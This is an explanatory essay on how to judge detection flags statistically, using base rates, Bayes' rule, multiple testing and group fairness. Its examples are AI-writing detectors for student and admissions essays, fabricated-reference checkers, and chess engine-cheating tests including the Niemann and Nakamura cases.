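If writing style contributes to false flags, a student who has had one is more likely than average to get another. Squaring the false positive rate would then understate the chance of two false flags on the same student. At a rate of 2.8%, squaring gives about 1 in 1,300 for any two essays.

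Real AI use also clusters, apparently much more than false flags do. In 2025, GPTZero flagged 53.7% of the essays under the definition used in the table. If those flags had been spread at random, 98% of applicants would have had at least one, but only 75.6% did, probably because applicants who use AI for one essay tend to use it for others.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel wanted to know how many applicants had used AI, so they chose their definition of a flag by the share of applicants it wrongly flagged. Only Pangram's "AI" label and GPTZero's "AI" label with high confidence kept that share below 1% on average among applicants from before ChatGPT. A university that checks a student's whole body of work should also measure errors per student, because an error rate of 2.8% per essay sounds tolerable even when it means wrongly flagging one innocent applicant in eight.

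### Long documents

A detector also makes many checks within a single long document. Turnitin breaks a paper into overlapping segments of a few hundred words. Pangram 3.1, the version used in the admissions study, scores texts of up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) whole and divides longer ones into windows. Most of the admissions essays would have fitted into one window, while a novel would be divided into hundreds.

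How errors add up depends on the rule for turning window scores into a verdict on the document. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a later version of Pangram on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction. They classed a book as having "no AI text" only if Pangram labeled every window human-written. One flagged window moved a book into the "light AI text" group, and flags on more than 25% of its windows moved it into the "substantial AI text" group.

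A novel of 80,000 words has about 220 windows of 360 words. If the detector wrongly flags one human window in 10,000, and the errors are independent, a wholly human novel has a 2.2% chance of losing its "no AI text" label. At one window in 1,000, the chance is 20%. Some of the 17.1% of books in the "light" group could therefore be entirely human work. A human novel of this length is much less likely to be put in the "substantial" group by mistake, because the detector would have to wrongly flag about 55 windows. Independent errors will practically never add up to that many, but the detector might make that many if the author's normal style resembles AI writing.

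In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the blogger veryfineprint looked for false flags in 45 old printed books that had never existed in digital form, so Pangram could not have learned them during training. Pangram divided the 2.9 million words into 8,029 segments and flagged four. All four contained text invented by the AI software that converted the scans, including a table in Chinese on a blank page, so Pangram was right to flag them. If the false-flag rate were 1 in 10,000, a test of this size would produce no false flags 45% of the time. The result is consistent with that rate, but by the rule of three it is also consistent with any rate up to about 1 in 2,700.

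Veryfineprint calculates that an author as prolific as Stephen King, with about 11.4 million published words, should expect about three false flags over a career even if the detector's false positive rate is 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one is 96%. Someone who wanted to accuse such an author could run every book through the detector and would almost certainly find a flagged passage to quote.

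Requiring several flagged passages makes an error less likely, but by less than people tend to think. Pollanen imagines a system that monitors 1,000 suspicious attributes, such as places visited, where an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if any 15 of the 1,000 are enough to trigger an alert, the chance is 0.0226%, since an innocent person already matches five on average. In a city of a million, that produces about 226 false alerts. For the same reason, a rule such as "three flagged passages" is easier to meet in a longer document, so a rule based on the share of passages flagged is safer.

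Turnitin's published "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4% is unsuitable for these calculations. Turnitin explains that the figure is the share of *highlighted* sentences that are human-written, not the share of human sentences that get highlighted. Putting 4% into the formula would wrongly give a human essay of 100 sentences a 98% chance of at least one highlighted sentence. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and these are far from it. Turnitin found that 54% of the wrongly highlighted sentences were right next to real AI writing, and only 10% were more than three sentences away from any.

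### Trying detectors until one flags

A suspicious teacher who gets no flag from one detector can easily paste the essay into another. If the errors of the detectors are independent and their false positive rates are α₁, α₂ and so on, the probability that at least one of them flags an innocent essay is

1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)…

If three detectors each have a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a human-written text is 3.0%. With ten such detectors, it is 9.6%. Even if the errors are not independent, the chance cannot be lower than the highest individual rate or higher than the sum of all the rates.

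A single bad detector can ruin the whole procedure. Three of the detectors that Park and colleagues tested, which rely on how predictable the words are, each wrongly flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts. If a teacher ran one of them on such a manuscript after two detectors with false positive rates of 0.1%, an innocent writer would almost certainly be flagged, even if the first two detectors had found nothing. A teacher who keeps trying detectors will eventually find one that bad. In the TOEFL study that Schnell describes, 89 of the 91 human essays were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors.

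This risk is smaller when detectors tend to make the same errors. Visokay and colleagues found that the commercial detector Pangram 4 could not count as an independent measurement because its errors were too closely tied to those of the company's open model. Trying both would add fewer false flags than trying two unrelated detectors, but for the same reason, agreement between them would be weaker evidence of AI use.

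A teacher can also run several checks with one detector, by lowering the threshold, counting "Mixed" as a flag or pasting in one section at a time. The choice of section can matter. Turnitin found in 2023 that false positives were more common in the first and last few sentences of a document, and changed how it combined their scores. If the teacher then submits only the report with the flag, a misconduct panel will probably judge it by the error rate of one test. To work out the real rate, the panel needs to know every detector and setting the teacher tried, including the ones that flagged nothing.

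## What a flag shows once the base rate is counted

To work out how likely a flagged student is to be innocent, a panel needs to know π, the base rate of cheating, as well as the test's real error rate. However good or bad the detector is, every flag is false in a course where nobody used AI and correct in one where everybody did. Most courses are somewhere in between, so the probability depends on both numbers.

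### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the detector's false positive and detection rates. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence. A 10% probability of guilt is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are π/(1 − π), where π is the base rate. The likelihood ratio for a flag is β/α, which is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a guilty essay than an innocent one. The posterior probability is the posterior odds divided by one plus the posterior odds.

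A detector that flags 1% of innocent essays and 90% of guilty ones has a likelihood ratio of 90. If 1% of essays are guilty, the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 99 and the posterior odds for a flagged essay are 90 to 99, a probability of 47.6%. The table shows the results at three base rates when a university checks 100,000 essays, each by a different student.

| Base rate | Guilty students flagged | Innocent students flagged | Probability that a flagged student is guilty |
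|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |

As the base rate rises from 1% to 50%, the probability that a flagged student used AI rises from just under half to nearly certain. The number of innocent students flagged falls only from 990 to 500, and only because there are fewer innocent students, since each one's risk of being flagged is 1% in every row.

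A high base rate may make things worse for honest students who are flagged. At a base rate of 50%, a panel would see 90 guilty students for every innocent one. If it always believed the detector, it would almost always be right, so it would have little reason to listen carefully to the innocent student.

The false positive rate affects the posterior much more than the detection rate does. At a base rate of 1%, raising β from 90% to 99% increases the posterior only from 47.6% to 50%, while cutting α from 1% to 0.1% increases it to 90.1%. In the largest test of Pangram on mixed English documents, α was at most 0.03% and β about 97%, which gives a likelihood ratio of more than 3,000. A flag from such a detector would be right about 97% of the time even if only 1% of students cheated, provided the error rates held for those students' essays. No likelihood ratio gives certainty, however, because,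 as Schnell points out, a posterior of 100% would need a text that no human could have written.

People tend to give base rates too little weight, which psychologists call base rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) describes the standard example of breast cancer screening. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive result are ill, but even doctors often give the 80% detection rate as the answer. Lawyers call a similar mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. Counting people, as in the table above, makes the mistake easier to avoid.

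### Critics and defenders of detectors

Critics of detectors often only multiply a false positive rate by a number of papers. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) repeats Vanderbilt's estimate of 750 wrongly flagged papers out of 75,000. Do, who runs an education technology company, concludes that a score can justify a closer look but never a verdict.

The figure of 750 is a fair measure of the possible harm to honest students, and it barely depends on the base rate. But a panel cannot use it to decide whether to believe a particular flag. Suppose the detector catches 90% of AI-written papers. If AI wrote 1% of the 75,000 papers, the detector would correctly flag 675, and about half of all its flags would be false. If AI wrote 10%, it would correctly flag 6,750, and one flag in eleven would be false.

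Examples in which most flags are false usually assume that cheating is rare. In an example from Schnell, 84% of flags are false at a base rate of 1%. With the same detector and a base rate of 50%, 95% of flags are correct.

Defenders can reply that AI use is no longer rare. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports that half of the student work Turnitin checked showed at least some evidence of AI writing. That makes a base rate of 1% look implausible for most take-home essays. But the figure includes AI use that teachers allowed, and it comes from the detector whose flags are in dispute.

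Critics and defenders of detectors are mostly answering different questions. A detector can harm many honest students even when nearly all its flags are correct, as the critics say, but the defenders are right that a flag is often much stronger evidence than the critics' examples suggest.

### A rare offence: fabricated references

Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist, and conferences have started using automated checkers to find these citations. Such citations are rare enough that most of the checkers' flags are false.

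In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built a test set of 2,526 references, some correct and some with fabricated or wrong details, and ran a range of checkers on it. Most were general-purpose language models that had to judge each reference from memory. More than half of the test references were bad, but Kim and colleagues consider about 2% realistic for a conference. The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule at the 2% base rate.

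| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a flagged reference is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 9.5 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 5.7 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a lookup tool | 99.0% | 43.1% | 2.3 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 1.3 | 3% |
| Two-stage system | 99.0% | 3.7% | 27 | 35% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags were the most credible of any independent checker's, but five out of six would be false. It also missed more than half of the bad references. The two-stage system did better, but about two-thirds of its flags would be false. Its first stage is a checker that Kim and colleagues developed alongside the test, so they treat its result as an upper limit.

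Giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a reference lookup tool made its flags less credible. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match, even though bibliographic databases are incomplete. In tests from the same period, its false positive rate was about 3.4 times as high with the tool as without it.

The 2% is a share of references, and a paper has many. If a paper has 40 correct references and a checker has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false flag is 87%, so a conference that rejected papers on a single flag would reject most honest authors.

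Even so, a checker whose flags are right 16% of the time can be useful, because an editor can usually find out whether a flag is right by searching for the reference for a few minutes. An AI detector's flags must be right more often to be equally useful, because no comparable search can show who wrote an essay.

### How many students break the rules

Survey estimates of the base rate vary widely with the question asked. In a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK, 94% had used generative AI to prepare assessed work (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*). The most common use was asking for an explanation of a concept (61%). A quarter had generated text and edited it before including it, and 12% had put AI-generated text directly into their work, up from 3% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

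The 94% is almost useless as a base rate for misconduct, since many universities allow or even require some of these uses. The 12% is closer, but it counts students who had *ever* pasted AI text into an assignment. If each of them did so in one assignment out of six, only 2% of assignments would contain pasted AI text. For the detector in the main example, the probability of guilt after a flag would be 99.9% at a base rate of 94%, 92% at 12%, and 65% at 2%.

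American surveys have the same problem. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* reports that 57% of 1,433 students use AI in their coursework at least weekly. According to infoDOCKET's *Most College Students Use AI Even as Institutions Lag on Clear Policies* (2026), which covers the same research, 42% of students say their school discourages AI in most circumstances, and 11% say it prohibits AI outright. But students most often used AI to get help with material they did not understand and to check answers, which may leave no trace in an essay. In a survey of American teenagers reported by Education Week (2026), one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots.

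Students also have a reason to understate their own misconduct. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, found that undergraduates report much more misuse of AI by their peers than by themselves. They surveyed a national sample of 1,003 college students, according to a summary from their university (Dartmouth, 2026). Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, reports that only a minority said they used AI for tasks such as writing essays, but most said they knew peers who did.

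Some students were probably not candid, but both answers could be true. If 10% of students have AI write their essays, and each student knows the habits of 20 others, about 88% of students will know at least one who does. A survey about peers can therefore make misconduct look nearly universal when it isn't.

The admissions study is better evidence because it does not depend on what anyone admits, and because the program banned all use of generative AI from 2023. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel found that GPTZero flagged at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 22% of applicants in 2023, 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. All these applicants had signed a statement that they had not used generative AI. The study also cites a 2024 survey in which 30% of college applicants said they had used AI to help write their personal essays, and 6%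 of all applicants said they had used it for a final draft.

The 56% is a share of people, but a panel usually has to judge a piece of work. GPTZero flagged 29.4% of the individual essays in 2025, so using 56% as the base rate for a single essay would overstate the prior odds about threefold.

### When students may use some AI

The main example assumes that every innocent student wrote without AI. If a university permits some AI help, flags on students who used it within the rules can make every flag much weaker evidence of misconduct.

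Suppose that 10% of students broke the rules, and that one in five of the rest used AI in a permitted way, such as polishing their prose. Suppose also that the detector flags half of those polished essays, a rate within the range that GPTZero and Pangram showed on AI-polished abstracts. The false positive rate among innocent students is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%, and the likelihood ratio drops from 90 to about 8. The probability that a flagged student is guilty falls from 90.9% to 48%.

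Widespread AI use therefore makes a flag more credible only if that use is forbidden, because permitted use adds innocent students whose work looks like a violation. Anyone who cites the 94% as a reason to trust flags has to say how much of that use was against the rules.

### Estimating the base rate without accusing anyone

A university can estimate its own base rate from the share of essays a detector flags, without deciding which flags are correct. Flags come from guilty essays at the rate β and from innocent ones at the rate α, so

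flag rate = πβ + (1 − π)α.

Solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − α) / (β − α).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978. The flag rate for the 2025 admissions essays was 29.4%, and α averaged about 0.2% in the three cycles before ChatGPT. Nobody knows which applicants used AI, so the researchers could not measure β, but we can try several values. π is 29.3% if GPTZero flags every forbidden essay, 32.5% if it flags 90% of them, and 41.8% if it flags 70%. The higher figures are more realistic because the program also banned partial AI use, which GPTZero's strictest label often misses.

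A university that does not know β can still subtract α from the flag rate to get a lower limit on π. Visokay and colleagues mention studies that did this for peer reviews and Wikipedia articles, and argue that researchers should treat a detector's score as a noisy measurement rather than a label.

There is also a limit on how many flags can be false. Out of N essays, at most N × α are false flags, so the false share of all flags cannot be more than

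α / flag rate.

The share of flags that are false is at most the false positive rate (α) divided by the flag rate. For the 2025 admissions essays, this is 0.2%/29.4%, or less than 1%. If a university's flag rate is 3% and its α is 1%, up to a third of its flags could be false.

The same formula shows that most flags can be correct even when many papers are falsely flagged. A 20% threshold would have flagged 10.3% of Turnitin's first 65 million papers. If the company's 1% false positive rate held, at most about one in ten of those flags would have been false, or roughly 650,000 papers.

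*LLM-Generated or Human-Written* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) uses the correction to examine a decision by arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science because it believed many were AI-generated. One of the study's two methods uses adjectives to estimate the AI-written share of a whole collection, without labelling individual papers. For papers from 2020 to 2022, it estimated that 13.1% of reviews and 1.9% of other papers were AI-generated, which was nearly all error. After correcting each group by its own 2020–2022 rate, the study estimated that AI generated 21.4% of reviews and 14.0% of other papers from 2023 to 2025. Without the correction, much of the apparent difference would have come from the way people write reviews.

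Some uncertainty remains after the correction. For reviews from 2025, the corrected estimate was 28.2%, but Elazar and Antoniak got 43.3% from Pangram, which had falsely flagged none of the older papers.

The formula also assumes that α and β are the same in the new collection as in the collection used to measure them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a program that looks for similar remarks in peer reviews, and calls this assumption plausible but untested for some of its comparisons. When the flag rate is below α, the formula gives a negative base rate, which the study replaces with zero.

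Errors in α matter most when cheating is rare. If a university flags 2% of essays and β is 90%, the estimated base rate is 1.7% if α is 0.5%, 1.1% if α is 1%, and zero if α is 2%. At a flag rate of 30%, the same range of α moves the estimate by only about one percentage point.

### Whose base rate applies to this student?

A base rate describes a group, and every student belongs to many groups. In the admissions study, 56% of all applicants were flagged, compared with 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Younger applicants were also flagged more often. Each group gives different prior odds for the same person, and statistics alone doesn't determine which group to use, a difficulty known as the reference-class problem.

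The members of a narrower group are more like the student, but there is less data about them, and a group that contains only this student has no base rate.

The base rate also depends on how a case reaches the panel. Isley, Gaebler and Goel asked five admissions officers to judge essays, about half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. Of the essays that the officers thought were more likely AI, GPTZero had classed 67.8% as AI, so the officers' suspicion roughly doubled the odds of that classification. If teachers have similar judgement and 10% of all essays are AI-written, about 19% of the essays they find suspicious will be. A panel can use that higher base rate for a case that began with a teacher's suspicion, but it must not also count the suspicion as separate evidence.

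The false positive rate also depends on the reference class, and as Garland stresses, an assessor generally does not know how a particular student writes. Suppose that a detector has an α of 1% overall but flags 20% of one honest student's essays because of that student's style. The likelihood ratio for this student is 4.5, not 90. At a base rate of 10%, the probability of guilt after a flag is 33%, but a panel using the overall rate would put it at 90.9%.

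### Should a panel use group rates?

The case for using group rates is that they can make the probabilities more accurate. If international applicants use forbidden AI more often, a single base rate for everyone will understate the probability of guilt for flagged international applicants and overstate it for flagged domestic ones.

Knowing the applicant's group adds little when the detector is good. If we take the two flag rates as rough base rates and use the detector from the main example, the probability of guilt after a flag is 99.5% for an international applicant and 98.3% for a domestic one. The group matters much more when the evidence is weak. With a likelihood ratio of 2, the probabilities are 82% and 56%. Even with no evidence from the essays, an international applicant would have a 69% probability of guilt, which would be enough for a panel that only had to find misconduct more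 likely than not.

Group rates have the most influence when there is little evidence about what the student did. An honest student from abroad cannot control how often other students from abroad use AI. Gallup found that 27% of male students and 17% of female students use AI daily for coursework, but few people would accept that a panel needs less evidence against a man.

A panel should use the same base rate for every student who did the same assignment under the same rules. A take-home essay can reasonably have a higher base rate than one written under supervision, because that difference applies to all the students equally. Group data is still useful for checking whether a detector's error rates differ between groups of students, as Isley, Gaebler and Goel did.

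### What different base rates rule out

Even if a panel ignores group membership, groups with different base rates cannot have equal results in every respect. The proof is a rearrangement of Bayes' rule. If P is the posterior probability after a flag, then P/(1 − P) = π/(1 − π) × β/α. Solving for α gives

α = β × π/(1 − π) × (1 − P)/P.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same probability of reoffending for both groups.

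Both statements were true. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If P and β are the same for both groups, the identity implies that α is 1.6 times as high for the black defendants. A test can have the same α, β and P in both groups only if their base rates are equal or the test makes no false positives.

The same calculation applies to the admissions essays. If the detector had equal error rates for international and domestic applicants, a flag would be slightly less credible for domestic applicants, since about 1.7% of those flagged would be innocent, compared with 0.5% of flagged international applicants. For flags to be equally credible at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be 3.6 times as high for international applicants as for domestic ones.

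*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) raises a serious objection to judging fairness by false positive rates, which is that a group's rate depends on who is in the group. In its example of a detention program, adding more people to the data who would never reoffend lowers the rate, although the program still detains just as many people who would not have reoffended. A university could similarly lower a group's rate by including lab reports that the detector never flags, without helping any student whose essays it does flag.

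That is a good reason to compare groups on the same assignment, but a weaker reason to give up on equal false positive rates for AI detectors. COMPAS predicts what people will do, so members of a group with a higher reoffending rate will tend to have higher scores even if they never reoffend. An AI detector scores a text that already exists, and other students' cheating does not change an honest student's essay. A university can therefore reasonably demand the same false positive rate in every group and accept that its flags will be a little more credible in some groups than in others.

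## Finding suspects by searching: the look-elsewhere effect in chess

A flag is also weaker evidence when somebody found it by searching. If you test enough people or games, some honest ones will produce results that look damning, and anyone who picks those out afterwards will seem to have strong evidence. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. It matters in chess because officials can test thousands of players a week, and anyone can download a famous player's games and look for something odd.

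### Local and global significance

Particle physicists often search for a new particle by sorting collisions by mass and looking for a bump, a mass at which they see more collisions than known physics predicts. Chance can also produce bumps. The **local** p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a bump at least as large as the observed one at a particular mass, and it is the right number if a theory predicted that mass in advance. If the physicists scanned a range of masses and picked the largest bump, they need the **global** p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a bump at least that large anywhere in the range. The **trial factor** is the global p-value divided by the local one.

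When the ATLAS experiment searched for the Higgs boson, it found a bump 5.9 standard deviations above expectation. The probability of a chance bump at least that large at that particular mass, called the local probability, was 1.7 in a billion. But the physicists had searched a wide range of masses, and the global probability, of such a bump anywhere in that range, was 1.7 in ten million, or 5.1 standard deviations. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) puts the ratio of global to local probability, called the trial factor, at about 100. The Higgs result was still strong after this correction, but the same trial factor would turn a local probability of 1 in 1,000 into a global one of about 1 in 10.

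Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, derived an approximation for the most common kind of search:

trial factor ≈ 1 + 1.25 × N × z.

Here z is the local significance in standard deviations, and N is roughly the number of independent places where a bump could appear. In their example N is 5.6, so a bump of 4 standard deviations has a trial factor of about 29. The factor is much larger than N because the physicists also shift the position of the bump until it fits the data best. An accuser who chooses the first and last game of a winning streak gains from the same kind of adjustment.

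It is often unclear how much searching to count. Grosso and colleagues point out that a bump in a graph may impress the student who scanned only that graph, but not the head of an experiment that runs hundreds of such scans. In 1968 the physicist Rosenfeld estimated that physicists across the field were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone would then produce several bumps of 4 standard deviations and hundreds of 3, so he advised theorists to wait for nearly 5. People are also poor at judging bumps by eye. Grosso and colleagues retell a story about a program that hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones. The first experimenter to try it picked out two simulated graphs as significant and dismissed his own.

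### How Regan's chess test works

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the only statistical method that FIDE, the international chess federation, has approved for detecting engine use. It compares a player's moves with those expected from an honest player of the same strength.

An engine first evaluates the possible moves in each position. The model then estimates how likely a player with a given Elo rating is to choose each of them. Elo ratings measure skill from past results: a master has about 2200 and a strong grandmaster 2600. Regan fitted the model to games that people at each rating level played in person from 2010 to 2019. The central equation, which Regan (2023) gives in *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, amounts to

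pᵢ = p₁ʳ, with r depending on the move,

where p₁ is the probability of the engine's first choice and pᵢ the probability of another move. The exponent r is 1 for a move as good as the first choice and grows as the move gets worse. Suppose that a position has three reasonable moves, with exponents 1, 2 and 3. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, they are about 54%, 30% and 16%. A stronger player has larger exponents for the inferior moves, and so finds the best one more often.

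Adding up p₁ over all the positions gives the expected number of matches with the engine. The test expresses the difference from the actual number as a z-score:

z = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation.

A player rated about 2100 should match the engine Stockfish on about 50 moves in 100. If we treat each move as a coin flip, the standard deviation is 5, so 60 matches give z = 2 and 65 give z = 3. Matching 60% of 400 moves gives z = 4, so a small advantage becomes much stronger evidence over more games. Regan's actual test also includes two other measures of move quality and lowers the z-scores by 10–15% because moves in the same game are not independent.

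In *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, a November 2022 talk, Regan converts z-scores into the odds that a fair player would do at least that well by chance, which are 1 in 741 for z = 3 and 1 in 31,574 for z = 4. He warns that these are not the odds of guilt, which also depend on the base rate of cheating. He roughly estimates that 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person, and 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 online.

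The table combines these figures using Bayes' rule. It assumes that a cheat would always score at least that high.

| z-score | Frequency under fair play | Odds of guilt, over the board | Odds of guilt, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 0.07–0.15 to 1 | 7–15 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,574 | 3–6 to 1 | 300–600 to 1 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 350–700 to 1 | 35,000–70,000 to 1 |

Among players who score as high as z = 4 over the board, the odds of cheating are between 3 to 1 and 6 to 1, so between one in seven and one in four of them are innocent. Online, fewer than one in 300 players with the same score are innocent.

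The assumption about cheats favours the accuser. If only one cheat in ten scores 4 or more, the odds that the player cheated fall to between 30 and 60 to 1 online and to between 0.3 and 0.6 to 1 over the board. The over-the-board player is then probably innocent. Regan argues in the same talk that low sensitivity does not change the odds, because an insensitive test is also less likely to give an honest player a score of 4 or more. I think this is a mistake, because fair play by definition produces such a score once in 31,574 performances, however many cheats the test misses.

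### A thousand players in one week

Regan saw the problem of searching early on. In January 2013, newspapers were covering suspicions about a Bulgarian player who had performed far above his rating at a tournament in Croatia. Writing about the case in *The Crown Game Affair*, Regan looked at one issue of *The Week in Chess*, a free collection of recent tournament games, which contained games by 1,010 players. If all of them played fairly, we should still expect about one result with odds of 1,000 to 1 against it, and the chance of at least one is 64%. Someone who tested everybody and reported only the player with that result would be accusing an honest player who had been lucky.

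Regan therefore gave such results weight only when there was also evidence from outside the player's results and moves. He treated odds of a million to one differently because, at about 1,000 players a week, such a result would appear in the collection by chance only about once in 20 years.

An official can also search through reasons to suspect a player. Regan contrasts a player caught with a phone with one who wears green sneakers. Few honest players carry a phone during a game, and a phone could help a player cheat, so a high z-score for that player means a lot. Green sneakers may be even rarer, but they have nothing to do with cheating, and an official who treated them as suspicious could find something equally odd about almost anyone.

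### Screening and the full test

FIDE's statistical testing has two stages, which Regan (2025) explains to arbiters in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*. The screening test quickly compares every player's moves with broad averages for their rating. Its scores are scaled like the number of heads in 100 coin flips, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so 65 corresponds to z = 3 and 70 to z = 4. Regan chose this scale instead of z-scores partly to remind people that screening results are not for judging guilt.

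He estimates that players produce nearly 100,000 sets of results a year in prize events. So even if nobody cheated, we should expect about 135 scores of 65 or more each year and about three of 70 or more. In 2023, one player rated in the 1400s got a 75 but won only 4 points out of 9, which would be a surprisingly poor result for someone cheating with an engine.

The full test takes hours per game and calculates probabilities for the exact positions the player faced. It often lowers a high screening score, because the player had many positions where the best move was obvious. But it cannot remove the effect of luck if officials run it on the same games, since an honest player who happened to find unusually many good moves still found them. Grosso and colleagues say that physicists should either follow up a screening result with independent data, which in chess means other games, or correct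 for the search.

The official thresholds are in FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), which have applied since 18 November 2024:

- 5.00 over the board, if there is no other evidence
- 4.25 online, if there is no other evidence
- 2.50 as support for other evidence.

When statistics are the only evidence, a score above the relevant threshold creates a presumption of cheating, and the player has to prove innocence if FIDE brings a case. The thresholds are the same as in the April 2022 draft of FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations*.

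If officials gave the full test to 100,000 fair performances a year, they would expect a score above 5.00 about once every 35 years, about one a year above 4.25, and about 620 a year above 2.50. A score of 2.50 is therefore useful support only if other evidence pointed to the player before anyone looked through the scores. The rules address part of this problem. Under them, a complaint is manifestly unfounded if it is based only on the unsupported assumption that somebody is playing too well for their rating.

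The frequencies for high z-scores also depend on the bell curve being accurate far out in its tail. Confirming a rate of 1 in 3.5 million directly would take, by the rule of three, over ten million fair performances with none above 5.00. Regan instead ran millions of simulated trials with "Frankenstein" players made by resampling. The simulations are a good check on the effects of luck, but they can't show whether a particular player's rating is up to date. During the pandemic, many young players improved while their official ratings stayed frozen, and Regan spent much of his time estimating how strong they had become. A player whose rating is too low will keep getting high z-scores without cheating.

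### Hans Niemann

On 4 September 2022 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament and suggested that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted cheating online as a teenager but denied ever cheating over the board, as FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case* (2023) recounts.

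The statistics against Niemann mostly concerned online games. Chess.com reported that he had probably cheated in more than 100 games on its site. It found little statistical evidence that he had cheated in person, according to Stabroek News' *Carlsen, Niemann moving on from cheating scandal* (2023).

For FIDE, Regan analysed the Sinquefield Cup and 13 of Niemann's other over-the-board tournaments from the previous three years, and found no statistical evidence of cheating. Chess.com reported in *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling* that Regan estimated Niemann had cheated in 32 to 55 online games, well below Chess.com's own estimate. FIDE's ethics commission fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing and cleared him of the other charges. KEYT reported that the commission called the case "an in-between situation", in which a complaint can be well-founded even though the suspect is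 not found guilty.

Testing a whole run of tournaments was important because an accuser who picked only the best one could easily have found a result that looked suspicious. A fair player has a 27% chance of scoring above z = 2 in at least one of 14 tournaments.

But averages can miss occasional cheating. The commission accepted Carlsen's argument that statistics are very unlikely to catch a top grandmaster who gets help on a single move, according to ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros*. Suppose a grandmaster plays 270 moves in a tournament and would normally match the engine on 60% of them, with a standard deviation of about 8 matches. Help with one move in each of nine games adds at most nine matches, which raises the z-score by only 1.1. Regan's result is therefore good evidence that Niemann did not use an engine regularly in those tournaments, but only weak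 evidence against rare help at critical moments.

*Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) proposes a test that also uses the order of moves, to catch players whose accuracy rises just after a position becomes difficult. In the paper's simulations, the test detected cheats whose overall match rate looked normal. Repeating an ordinary test after every round increases the chance of a false flag, so Turk and Polson designed theirs to let officials check a player continuously.

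### Kramnik and Nakamura's winning streak

In November 2023 the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik drew attention to a streak by Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players. In 46 online games with three minutes per player, Nakamura had won 45 and drawn one. Kramnik called for an investigation into how probable such a streak was, but did not explicitly accuse Nakamura of cheating. Nakamura replied that Kramnik had cherry-picked the streak from thousands of games.

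Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, answered Kramnik with Bayes' rule. Nakamura's rating was 366 points higher than his opponents' on average, which gives him about an 89.2% chance of winning each game. The probability of winning exactly 45 out of 46 is then

46 × 0.892⁴⁵ × 0.108 ≈ 0.029, or about 1 in 35.

They assumed that a cheat would certainly have produced the streak, which makes it 35 times as likely if Nakamura cheated as if he played fairly. For the base rate, they used a remark by another former world champion, Viswanathan Anand, that about one online player in 10,000 cheats. At that rate, the probability that Nakamura is innocent is 99.65%. At a rate of 1 in 500, it is 93.5%.

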